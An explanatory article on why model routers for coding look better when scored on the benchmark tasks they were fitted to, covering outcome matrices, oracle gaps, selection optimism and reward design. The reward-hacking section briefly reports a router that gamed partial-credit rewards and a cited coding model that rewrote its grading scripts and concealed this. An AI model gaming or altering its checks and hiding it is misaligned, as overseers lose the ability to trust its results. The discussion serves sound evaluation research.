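# Model routers trained and scored on the same coding benchmarks: how the score misleads and how to test a router properly

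## What a model router is and how its benchmark score is produced

A model router is a program that picks which language model will do each task, or each step of a task. It chooses from a candidate pool, a fixed set of models that differ in price and ability, usually to save money without losing quality. In software work, a typical task is to fix a reported bug. The models mostly work as agents, which open files, run commands, edit code and run tests over many turns before they submit a result.

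Many builders of coding routers fit them to public benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks, and then report the router's score on the same benchmarks. To judge that score, a reader needs to know how it is produced, from how a single code change is graded to which tasks count.

### Why people route coding tasks

The main reason to use a router is cost. An agent resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, and *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites a study in which an average agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an average chat turn about code. Models also differ far more in price than in ability. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of them for $16.60, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% for $22.60, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for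 $391.30. Gemini cost 17 times as much as DeepSeek and solved eight percentage points more of the tasks. Anyone who could predict which tasks DeepSeek would solve could save most of the cost of using Gemini.

A router might also raise quality if the models are good at different things. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they are across broad subject areas, with different models leading on mathematics, code and logic. The case is weaker within bug fixing. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) examined published results on three benchmarks and found that the strongest model also solved 94%, 91% and 77% of the tasks that a weaker model solved. So a cheaper model can often replace the strongest one but seldom solves a task that the strongest one fails, and most routers for this kind of work aim to reduce cost.

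Such routers are already in commercial products. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) describes one that chooses a model based partly on how hard a bug looks to diagnose and which models are available at that moment. Cloudflare has one in public beta. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that, on the company's own benchmark, it scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost.

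### How routers choose

The simplest design is nearest-neighbour lookup. The router stores past tasks with each model's result on them. It converts the text of a new task into a list of numbers (an embedding), finds the stored tasks with the most similar embeddings, and picks the model that did best on those.

A trained classifier instead estimates the probability that each model will solve the task. NS and colleagues' router goes through the pool from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first model whose estimated probability is at least 0.30.

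A language model can also act as the router. In *Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks*, Becker and Garg (2026) trained a small open model to read the bug report, inspect the code with read-only commands and choose one of three larger models.

A cascade starts with a cheap attempt and escalates if the attempt goes badly. In the version by Son and colleagues, the cheap model works for a few turns, then a trained predictor uses the record so far to estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the estimate is low, an expensive model starts over from the original report. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" only for a single decision and treats cascading as a separate technique. The difference matters little for scoring, except that the cost of an escalated task has to include the abandoned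 attempt.

### How a benchmark grades one task

The benchmark that matters most here is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

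For each task, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file listing which lines to change, without seeing the tests used to grade the patch. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the grading software then sets up an isolated copy of the project, applies the patch, runs the tests and records the result. Two groups of tests count. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, pass both before and after the original fix and catch patches that break something else. The median task has 51 regression tests.

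OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a well-posed task from the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. A patch scores 1 if all the tests in both groups pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores 0.

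Most of the router studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after software developers had screened 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and leaked solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Newer related benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, surveyed in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), use longer and harder tasks of the same kind. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead uses self-contained programming-contest problems and grades solutions on hidden pairs of inputs and outputs. It labels each problem with its release date, so an evaluator can use only problems newer than a model's training data.

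A model's grade depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs it on a task and grades the result. Changing the harness can affect the grade more than changing the model. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on one SWE-bench subset ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. Results from one harness are therefore weak evidence of which model a router should pick under another.

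### From grades to a router's score

Once every model in the pool has attempted every task, the results go into an outcome matrix with one row per task and one column per model. Each cell records whether the model solved the task and what the attempt cost. The invented example below has six tasks and, for simplicity, a flat price per task for each model. The last column shows which model a router chose.

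| Task | Small ($0.10) | Medium ($0.40) | Large ($1.00) | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | solved | Small |
| 2 | failed | solved | solved | Medium |
| 3 | failed | solved | solved | Large |
| 4 | failed | failed | solved | Large |
| 5 | solved | failed | failed | Medium |
| 6 | failed | failed | failed | Large |

Scoring the router requires no new model runs. For each task, the evaluator looks up the recorded result and cost for the model the router chose, then counts the successes and adds up the costs.

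| Policy | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Small | 2 of 6 (33%) | $0.60 |
| Always Medium | 3 of 6 (50%) | $2.40 |
| Always Large | 4 of 6 (67%) | $6.00 |
| Router | 4 of 6 (67%) | $3.90 |
| Oracle | 5 of 6 (83%) | $2.10 |

Large is the best fixed model, the single model with the highest score when it gets every task. A router has to beat it on quality or match it at lower cost, and this one matches it for 35% less. The oracle is an imaginary router that knows the outcome matrix in advance and picks the cheapest model that succeeds on each task. No model succeeds on task 6, so the table uses Small's cost for the oracle there. The oracle gap is the oracle's score minus the best fixed model's, which here is one task in six, or 17 points.

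Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, put this in symbols. Let Y(i, m) be 1 if model m solves task i and 0 if it does not, and let r(i) be the router's choice for task i out of N tasks. Then

router's score = (1/N) Σ Y(i, r(i))

oracle's score = (1/N) Σ max over m of Y(i, m)

The best fixed model's score is computed in the reverse order, by averaging over the tasks first and then taking the maximum over the models. The oracle gap is therefore the share of tasks that the best fixed model fails and some other model solves. In the toy matrix, task 5 is the only such task. The router missed it, so its only advantage over the best fixed model is its lower price. It could have saved more, since Medium would have been enough for task 3 and no model was worth paying for on task 6.

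Becker and Garg built a real matrix of this kind. They ran each of three models three times on each of 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so each cell held a pass rate instead of a yes or no. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best fixed model at 83.4%, and the oracle reached 89.0%, a gap of 5.6 points.

Filling a matrix is the expensive part. Li and colleagues spent about $2,800 and 1,000 hours of GPU time on theirs, and Son and colleagues spent about $840 on three models. For well-known benchmarks, though, others have often already published the task-by-task results. NS and colleagues used such results to replay a set of routers without paying for any model calls. This saving gives builders a reason to keep reusing the same few hundred tasks.

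### Putting a price on failure

A router that predicts success still needs a rule for when a better chance is worth more money. A common one, in the form that Lu and colleagues use, gives each model a utility

U = (1 − λ) × predicted success − λ × normalised cost

and picks the model with the highest U. Lambda (λ) runs from 0, where only success counts, to 1, where only cost does. Normalised cost can be a model's price divided by that of the dearest model in the pool, which makes it 0.10 for Small, 0.40 for Medium and 1.00 for Large. Suppose the router's predicted chances of success on task 3 are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80.

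| λ | U of Small | U of Medium | U of Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Large |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | Medium |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.28 | Small |

The predictions are the same in all three rows. At λ = 0.2 the router sends the task to Large, as it did in the matrix. At 0.3 it picks Medium, which also solves the task and costs 60 cents less. At 0.6 it picks Small, which fails.

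The router switches from Large to Medium at exactly λ = 0.25. Dividing U by (1 − λ) gives predicted success minus λ/(1 − λ) times the cost, and at λ = 0.25 that factor is one third. An extra cost equal to the full price of Large is then justified only by at least 33 more points of predicted success, and smaller extra costs need proportionally smaller gains. Large costs more than Medium by 60% of Large's price, so it needs a gain of 20 points to break even, which is exactly the gain it offers. Son and colleagues use the divided form of the rule, with costs in dollars. In either form, a router has a curve of scores, one for each λ, and a published score is one point that somebody chose from that curve.

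### Which tasks may count

Machine-learning practitioners divide the tasks into three sets. They fit the router on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions of the router and to fix settings such as λ, and leave the test set unused until the end, when they measure the score they report. For example, Son and colleagues trained on 400 of the 500 Verified tasks and about 1,700 runs on artificial bugs, then used about 210 other artificial bugs to set the threshold for escalation. This left 100 Verified tasks that the router had not seen.

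An in-sample score is computed on tasks used to fit or choose the router, including the validation set as well as the training set. A held-out score is computed on tasks used for neither purpose. The distinction matters even when nobody trains on the validation tasks, because of selection optimism, the upward error that comes from picking the best of several scores on the same tasks. Part of that best score is luck that won't carry over to other tasks. A cross-benchmark test is stricter still, because it uses a benchmark that supplied no tasks for building the router.

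### Three faults with different causes

Overfitting, contamination and reward hacking can all push up a router's score, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Overfitting means learning features of the training tasks that do not carry over to new tasks. Suppose Small happened to solve most of the training tasks from Django, one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The router may then learn to send any task that mentions Django to Small. That rule fits the training tasks but may be useless for a company's own Django code.

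Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in the training data of a candidate model or the router. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam in advance. In the toy matrix, Small solved task 5 and both bigger models failed. Small may be good at this kind of bug, or its training data may have included the published fix. The matrix looks the same either way. If Small had seen the fix, the entire oracle gap comes from memorization, and a router that learns to send similar tasks to Small has learned a false pattern.

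Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Becker and Garg encountered it when they tried a training reward of 1 if the router picked the single best model for a task, 0.5 if its pick tied for the best pass rate, and 0 otherwise. The router ended up sending every task to Claude Opus 4.7, which tied for best so often that the router regularly earned 0.5 without doing any routing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies cases like this as flawed rewards, and separates them from cases in which an agent exploits a flaw in its environment to avoid doing the task.

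Overfitting and contamination can happen without anyone intending them. A fitting procedure picks up whatever predicts the labels, and a developer who trains a model on public code also trains it on the benchmark answers in that code. Reward hacking does not require malice either, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes it to a badly specified target. But the paper also describes a coding model that learned to rewrite the scripts that graded it and later to conceal this, and in that case the question of intent is harder to dismiss.

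The terms overlap in use. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by comparing an agent's results on validation tests with its results on held-out ones, a gap that others would call overfitting. Jain and colleagues mention contamination and overfitting together. The distinction still matters when checking a router, because different checks expose the three faults. Held-out tasks reveal overfitting but can miss contamination entirely, since a model that has memorised public fixes may know those in both the training and test sets. Tasks newer than the model are a better check for contamination. Fresh tasks may not expose reward hacking at all if they are scored with the same reward. The router that always chose Opus would have kept getting its half marks on any similar batch of tasks, and the quickest way to catch it was to look at which models it chose.

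## How scoring on the training tasks inflates the result

Suppose three models each solve 70% of tasks. They succeed and fail independently of one another, and nothing in a task's description helps predict which of them will solve it. Any router choosing among them will solve 70% of new tasks, the same as any single model.

A router could memorize, for each training task, a model that solved it. Scored on those same tasks, it would fail only where all three models failed, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. It would therefore score 97.3% on the training tasks but still 70% on new ones.

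Real routers can memorise their training results without anyone intending it. A nearest-neighbour router that uses only one stored task memorises perfectly, because the stored task most similar to a training task is that task itself. If the router uses ten neighbours, the task's own result is still one of the ten. A trained classifier with enough parameters can also memorise which model did best on each training task.

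The oracle scores 97.3% here too, so the pool has an oracle gap of 27 points, but no router could capture any of it on new tasks. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general form for models whose answers vary from run to run. If model m solves a task with probability p(m) and the runs are independent, at least one model succeeds with probability 1 − Π(1 − p(m)). A router that has to pick one model before seeing any answer cannot exceed the largest p(m). For ten models that each solve a task 10% of the time, the oracle scores 65.1% and such a router scores at most 10%.

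### How much of a measured oracle gap is luck

Real pools vary widely in how closely they resemble this example. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested a pool in which specialisation was unlikely. They trained five copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to 240 geometry problems. A copy covered a problem if it answered correctly at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did.

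Shuffling the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five copies destroys any specialisation, but the average gap was still 9.6 points after the shuffle. Picking the best copy using eight of its answers and scoring it on the other eight instead shrank the gap to 2.0 points.

Pools of different models have more real specialisation. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of nine models and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score stayed close to the original 82.7%, which was 14.3 points above the best router's score. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing between video generators, falls in between. Its best option chosen on one random seed kept 47% of its apparent advantage on another.

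*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on each task and estimated how much of the oracle's score came from lucky runs. Correcting for luck lowered the oracle's score on BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%, but did not lower it on an agentic version of LiveBench's coding tasks. The error in cost was larger, because an oracle that selects cheap successes also selects runs that happened to be cheap. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a command line, the correction raised the oracle's cost per task from 83 cents to $1.28. This error matters for coding routers because most are promoted as a way to save money.

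A builder can check for this kind of luck by filling the outcome matrix twice, choosing the winners from the first run and scoring them on the second. But this check does not detect memorisation, because a model may solve one particular task every time for reasons that have nothing to do with any other task. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) found oracle gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points on four general benchmarks, too large for chance to explain. The best router that saw only the prompt recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of these gaps.

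### Why a lookup by category inflates less

A router can store one best model per category of task instead of one per task, which leaves less room for memorisation. The table below gives the average in-sample score of such a router on 500 tasks, using the same kind of pool as before, in which each model independently solves 70% of tasks. Routing cannot help on new tasks with this pool, so the score on them is 70% in every row.

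| Categories | Tasks in each | In-sample score, 3 models | In-sample score, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 100 | 74% | 77% |
| 1 | 500 | 72% | 73% |

The first row is the memorising router. The last row is the best fixed model, whose score is also slightly too high because it was chosen for its score on these same tasks.

The pattern follows from how much a score varies by chance. On n tasks, a model with a true success rate of p has a measured score that typically strays from p by √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 14.5 points for a category of 10 tasks and 4.6 points for one of 100. The lookup takes the highest of these scores in each category, so it mostly collects upward errors. If there are N tasks in C equal categories and K models, then

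inflation ≈ √(p(1 − p) × C/N) × κ(K)

where κ(K) is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three models and 1.54 for ten. Four times as many categories double the inflation, and four times as many tasks halve it. The approximation is poor for categories of only a few tasks, so the table uses exact values there.

If three models each solved 70% of SWE-bench Verified, with independent successes, a router that picked the top-scoring model for each project would gain up to 6 points by luck alone. That is about the whole oracle gap that Becker and Garg measured on the benchmark. The inflation would be smaller with real models because their successes overlap heavily on bug-fixing tasks, and because luck will seldom change the choice when one model is clearly the best in a category.

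### Picking the best of several versions

Selection optimism arises in the same way when a builder makes several versions of a router and reports the best one. Suppose m versions are equally good, with a true score of p, and the builder scores them all on the same n tasks. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true score by about

√(p(1 − p)/n) × κ(m)

With p = 0.75 and n = 100, the square root is 4.3 points. For m = 20, κ is 1.87, so the winner looks about 8 points better than it is.

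| Versions tried | κ | Optimism on 100 tasks | Optimism on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.9 points | 4.9 points |

Some authors replace κ(m) with the simpler √(2 ln m). Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this approximation holds only for large m. For four versions (m = 4), it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

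The formula assumes that the versions' errors are independent, so it overstates the inflation when the routers are similar. Two routers with slightly different thresholds send most tasks to the same model and get the same results on them, so only the remaining tasks can make their scores differ. If each pair of versions gets different results on a share d of the tasks, p(1 − p) in the formula becomes d/2. For 20 versions that differ on 5% of tasks, the optimism is about 3 points on 100 tasks and 1.3 on 500. A builder who has kept the task-by-task results can measure d.

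The number m includes every version whose score affected the choice, including those the builder discarded. Combining five prompts, four escalation thresholds and five random seeds gives 100 versions. The choice of λ adds to m if the builder made it after seeing the scores, and so does the choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the router at which training stopped. Seeds involve selection only if the builder reports the best one instead of the average over all of them.

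The choice of candidate pool is the easiest to overlook because it looks like part of the set-up. A builder who drops a model because the router scored better without it has used the scores to choose the pool. Shihab and colleagues therefore say that builders should choose the pool on one set of data and evaluate the router on another. They also show that an ordinary confidence interval for the oracle gap can fail if the best fixed model was chosen on the same examples.

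Measurements on related systems give a rough idea of how large the inflation is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The error is small because the benchmark has 500 tasks and the leading entries solve many of the same ones. Even so, 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, choosing the leader on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half showed that the first score was 2.4 points too high on average.

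Small task sets inflate the score much more. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Anyone who tunes a language-model router's prompt this way faces the same problem.

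Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used larger evaluation sets in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* and found smaller errors. They ran automated prompt searches for eleven models, and the winning prompts' scores averaged 1 to 3 points above a reference value. Part of that difference arises because the reference value is an average over several prompts rather than the score of one selected prompt.

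A builder who has task-by-task results for every version can estimate how much picking the winner inflates its score. The method of Xu and colleagues repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of tasks, picks the version that scores best on it, and records how far that version's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. The correction is the average excess, scaled to the full number of tasks. In the half-split test, it cut the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. It does not correct for the inflation that comes from designing new versions in response to earlier scores.

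Scoring on fresh tasks avoids the need for a correction, but a few dozen tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average error in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### A lookup table fitted and scored on the same 294 questions

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of an in-sample result. Lee gave 14 models the same 294 questions, 98 each in Korean, English and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, including arithmetic, tool use and coding, with 14 questions per type in each language. Each model answered every question twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, settings meant to make the answers repeatable.

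Between two runs, 221 of the 4,116 cells in the outcome matrix (5.37%) changed between right and wrong, including 73 of the 588 coding cells (12%). Lee therefore counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. Under that rule, the best fixed model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274.

Lee then built a lookup table that assigned one model to each of the 21 combinations of type and language. Choosing the most accurate model for each combination gave 268 correct answers. Lee gave up six of these to lower the cost, mostly where a more expensive model's lead had not appeared in both runs, which left the final table with 262.

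| Policy | Correct, of 294 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | $7.69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash for everything | 244 | $0.47 |
| Lookup table | 262 | $3.33 |
| Lookup table with all coding sent to Grok 4.3 | 259 | $0.51 |

Lee states that all of this was "fitted and scored on the same 294 questions with no holdout". Splitting the data would have left seven questions per combination in each half, which Lee considered too few to be useful.

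The study does show that, on these 294 questions, choosing one model per task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions in the oracle gap, and adding language recovers two more. A more elaborate router could therefore gain at most six more on this set. The repeated run also shows that scores move when nothing has changed, a finding that doesn't require a holdout.

A score on the training questions cannot show that the table would beat Claude Opus 5 on new ones. Suppose the 14 models were equally good at everything, each solved 83% of questions, and their errors were independent. Choosing the best model for each group of 14 questions would then score about 98% on those same questions, and the gain over 83% would be entirely luck. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual inflation must be much smaller. But the table's lead is only 17 questions, or 5.8%, and the study has no data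 to show how much of that is luck.

The cost comparison also depends heavily on a few questions. Claude Opus 5 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by one question at 16 times the price, so the table's saving depends on which of the two is the baseline. Of the table's own cost, 88% comes from 14 Korean coding questions, which it sends to an expensive model that got nine of them right.

The evidence is even weaker for a coding router. The coding questions are self-contained contest problems from early 2025, older than most of the models. Each task type also comes from a single source, so the table may reflect which model suits each dataset rather than each task type.

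### When reusing a test set does harm

Lee settled the rule for trading accuracy against cost after seeing the results and comparing three interpretations of it on the same questions. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, where earlier results on a dataset influence what the analyst tries on it next. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end, because repeated use invalidates its statistical guarantee.

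Adaptive reuse of the same tasks can inflate a score more than picking the best router from a fixed list. Suppose a pool has two models, exactly one of them solves each task, and nothing predicts which. A builder makes 100 routers that choose at random and scores them on 100 tasks. The best will score about 62.5%. But the builder can also take every router that scored below 50%, reverse its choices, and let all 100 vote on each task. The routers are now slightly better than chance on these tasks, and voting amplifies that advantage. The combined router scores about 79% on these tasks and 50% on new ones.

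*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a defence called the reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If the training and holdout results roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

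The protection eventually runs out because, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted ideas it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. It also suits large datasets better than router benchmarks. On 100 tasks, a score already varies by about 4 points by chance, and extra noise would make a gain of a few points even harder to see.

Researchers who looked for this damage in heavily used benchmarks found much less than the theory allows. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test set for a collection of small images on which researchers had tuned their models for years. The models scored lower on the new images, but the best models' lead over more established ones grew. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the test with a larger collection. The researchers did not find more overfitting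 on CIFAR-10, although they had expected it because experiments there take less compute and tuning is heavier.

Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their score on one part of the test data and the organisers rank them on another. They too found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). Ordinary tuning often does no harm either. In about 60% of the searches analysed in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), tuning never replaced a setting with one that did worse on separate test data.

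Several conditions help explain these results, and router building meets only some of them. One is a large test set. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts a typical machine-learning test set at 10,000 examples or more. By the formula above, the best of 20 equally good versions would score only 0.8 points too high on 10,000 examples, compared with 8 points on 100 tasks. Router builders usually have a few hundred tasks and may hold out only 100, as in Son and colleagues' study.

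Overfitting also depends on how much there is to learn. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) simulated leaderboards on medical data and found strong overfitting when the answers were shuffled, which left nothing to learn, and moderate overfitting when the data were intact. Image classifiers had a great deal to learn, but a coding router often has little, since the oracle gap on bug fixing is small and the prompt predicts only part of it. This puts the router closer to the shuffled case.

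A test set may also be easier to overfit with a router because the router has few options. The overtuning paper cites theoretical work showing that a test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, while a router typically chooses among a handful of models.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set does less harm when the models under test resemble one another, for the same reason that similar routers inflate less. A builder who trains a router on separate tasks and then compares five neighbouring values of λ on 500 other tasks is in much the same position as the image researchers, and can expect an error of about a point or less. A builder who tries dozens of prompts, pools and seeds on 100 tasks, and revises the design after each score, should expect an error of several points. The image and Kaggle studies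 all concern models trained on one set and tested on another, so they can't be used to defend a score like the 97.3% above, where the router was scored on the tasks it was fitted to.

Even the favourable evidence is mostly about rankings. The image models kept their order on new data, but their accuracy fell. A router's builder usually makes a narrower claim, such as that the router scores within a point of the best fixed model at half the cost. An error of two or three points can overturn that claim even if the routers' ranking stays the same.

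## Choosing a reward that the router cannot satisfy without routing well

Testing a router on new tasks gives an unbiased score, but it doesn't fix a router that was trained towards the wrong goal. Training favours the choices that earn the highest average reward. If a single model earns nearly as much as careful routing would, the router tends to choose that model for every task, a failure known as routing collapse. The reward determines which model it chooses.

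### Three ways to earn reward with one model

A router rewarded for picking the right model can score well by always picking the model that is most often right. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three classifiers to predict the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that would answer an instruction well. The smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time, and all three classifiers reached between 79.2% and 79.4% accuracy by choosing it almost every time. Accuracy was the same when the description of each query was replaced with random numbers, and when the labels were shuffled.

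Giving the rarer labels more weight ended the collapse. The classifier then used all four models, and its accuracy fell to 41.6%. This result is weak evidence for Garg and Sagtani's conclusion that the task is learnable. A classifier that ignores the query picks each model at a fixed rate, so its recalls (the share of each model's tasks that it assigns correctly) add up to about 100%. The recalls here were 47.1%, 13.3%, 9.3% and 54.8%, which add up to 124.5%, not far above 100%, so most of the new variety was guessing.

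Other routers end up overusing the strongest model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) examined RouterBench, a collection of recorded results from 11 models. When the budget was generous, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, although an oracle that broke ties by price sent it fewer than 20%. On 94.7% of the queries, models with different prices did equally well, and a reward based only on quality does not favor the cheaper one.

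Lai and colleagues then split the routers' scores into each model's average over all queries and a query-specific part. When models tied, the averages alone favoured the expensive model 93% to 99% of the time in three kinds of router. The query-specific part alone favoured it 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. The preference for the expensive model also appeared on the routers' own training queries, so overfitting does not explain it.

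Always choosing the cheapest model pays when failure costs too little. *Router-R1* (2025) includes a cost reward that rises as the chosen model gets cheaper, whether or not the answer is right. The rest of the reward then has to make failure expensive enough. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, instead multiply the cost term by success:

reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

Here success is 0 or 1, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets the weight on cost. A cheap failure earns nothing.

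### The Applied Compute router

Becker and Garg of the company Applied Compute, who described their router in June 2026, had to deal with two of these collapses. Their router, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chose among Nemotron 3 Ultra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives each policy's pass rate on the 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs per model and task.

| Policy | Mean pass rate |
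|---|---|
| Always Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.710 |
| Always GPT-5.5 | 0.776 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.834 |
| Oracle | 0.890 |

The label for each task was the model with the highest pass rate, or the cheapest of them if several tied. Nemotron received about three quarters of the labels, yet it had a higher pass rate than both other models on only 24 tasks. Nearly all its labels therefore came from ties in which it was the cheapest model.

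A router that always chose Nemotron would have matched three quarters of the labels while solving only 71% of the tasks. To discourage this strategy, Becker and Garg repeated the tasks labelled for Opus and GPT-5.5 until each model had a third of the labels. On average, each of those tasks then had six times the weight of a task labelled for Nemotron.

This weighting implicitly sets how much a failed task counts relative to wasted money. Sending an Opus task to Nemotron lowers the chance of a fix, while sending a Nemotron task to Opus usually just wastes money. But the weighting came from balancing the labels, and a builder would do better to base it on what a failed task costs.

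Repeating rare labels also repeats their noise. GPT-5.5 was the sole best model on only 22 tasks, and on 18 of those it led by a single run. Such leads arise easily by chance, since two models that would each solve a task four times in five will show different pass rates over three runs 58% of the time.

#### Partial credit and the collapse onto Opus

Partial credit (1 for a sole best model, 0.5 for a tie) led the router to choose Opus every time, and the published scores show why. Opus scored 0.056 per task below the oracle, which adds up to about 28 tasks over the whole set. Each task was run three times, so Opus lost at least a third of a task wherever it fell short, and it can have fallen short on at most about 85 tasks. It was therefore best or tied on at least 82% of tasks, so always choosing it guaranteed an average reward of about 0.41. Nemotron's lower price made no difference in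 a tie, because both models earned 0.5.

Becker and Garg settled on a binary reward instead. The router earned 1 for choosing the labelled model, 0 for choosing either of the others and −1 for failing to choose.

The binary reward is 0 both for a failure and for a success that a cheaper model could have achieved. In one Django task, the router earned 0 for choosing Opus, which fixed the bug, because Nemotron could also fix it for less. The reward can also favour a model that fails often. Suppose that Opus solves every task in a group of tasks that the router cannot distinguish, and Nemotron solves 60% of them. Nemotron is the correct label for that 60%, so without reweighting, the router maximises its reward by always choosing Nemotron, which leaves 40% of the tasks unsolved.

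#### Precautions against overfitting

Training began from a prompt containing rules, drawn from the training set, about which model suits which task. Becker and Garg kept a rule only if it recurred across several repositories and relied on information available to the router. It also had to raise a model's chance of being best by at least 15 percentage points, and a rule favouring an expensive model had to justify the extra cost.

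Narrow, clearly located bugs went to Nemotron by default. One rule sent complaints about inconsistent behaviour to Opus if the function or class in question appeared in more than two source files, which the router could check with a search command. The prompt also listed plausible clues to ignore that had failed the tests, including the length of the bug report and whether it contained an error trace.

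These precautions make it less likely that the router learned the habits of one project, but they do not entirely separate training from testing. The decision to have no rule favouring GPT-5.5 was based partly on its 22 wins among all 497 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the 497 almost certainly include the held-out ones.

#### The held-out result

The router passed about 76% of held-out tasks, close to GPT-5.5's quality at about 25% less cost. It also did better than any of the three large models when they acted as the router. Always using Opus would have solved more tasks, judging by its 83.4% on the full set.

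Becker and Garg do not state how many tasks they held out or how they chose them, and they report no second benchmark. If they held out 100 tasks, the standard error of the router's score would be about 4 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the router beat a random choice. Nemotron cost about $0.39 per task and each of the other models cost roughly three times as much. The router cost 25% less than GPT-5.5, or about $0.88 per task. Sending a random 63% of tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron would cost the same and, based on the full-set scores, would pass about 79% of tasks.

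The prices are approximate, and the held-out tasks may be harder or easier than the full set. Even so, Opus would have to cost about four times as much as Nemotron for the random mix's pass rate to fall to the router's 76%. Applied Compute reports in a post that the router sends 73% of tasks to Nemotron, which is more favourable to the router. At average prices that split would cost about $0.60 per task, and a random mix at that price would pass about 74%. Both cost estimates could be right if the tasks sent to the larger models were unusually expensive.

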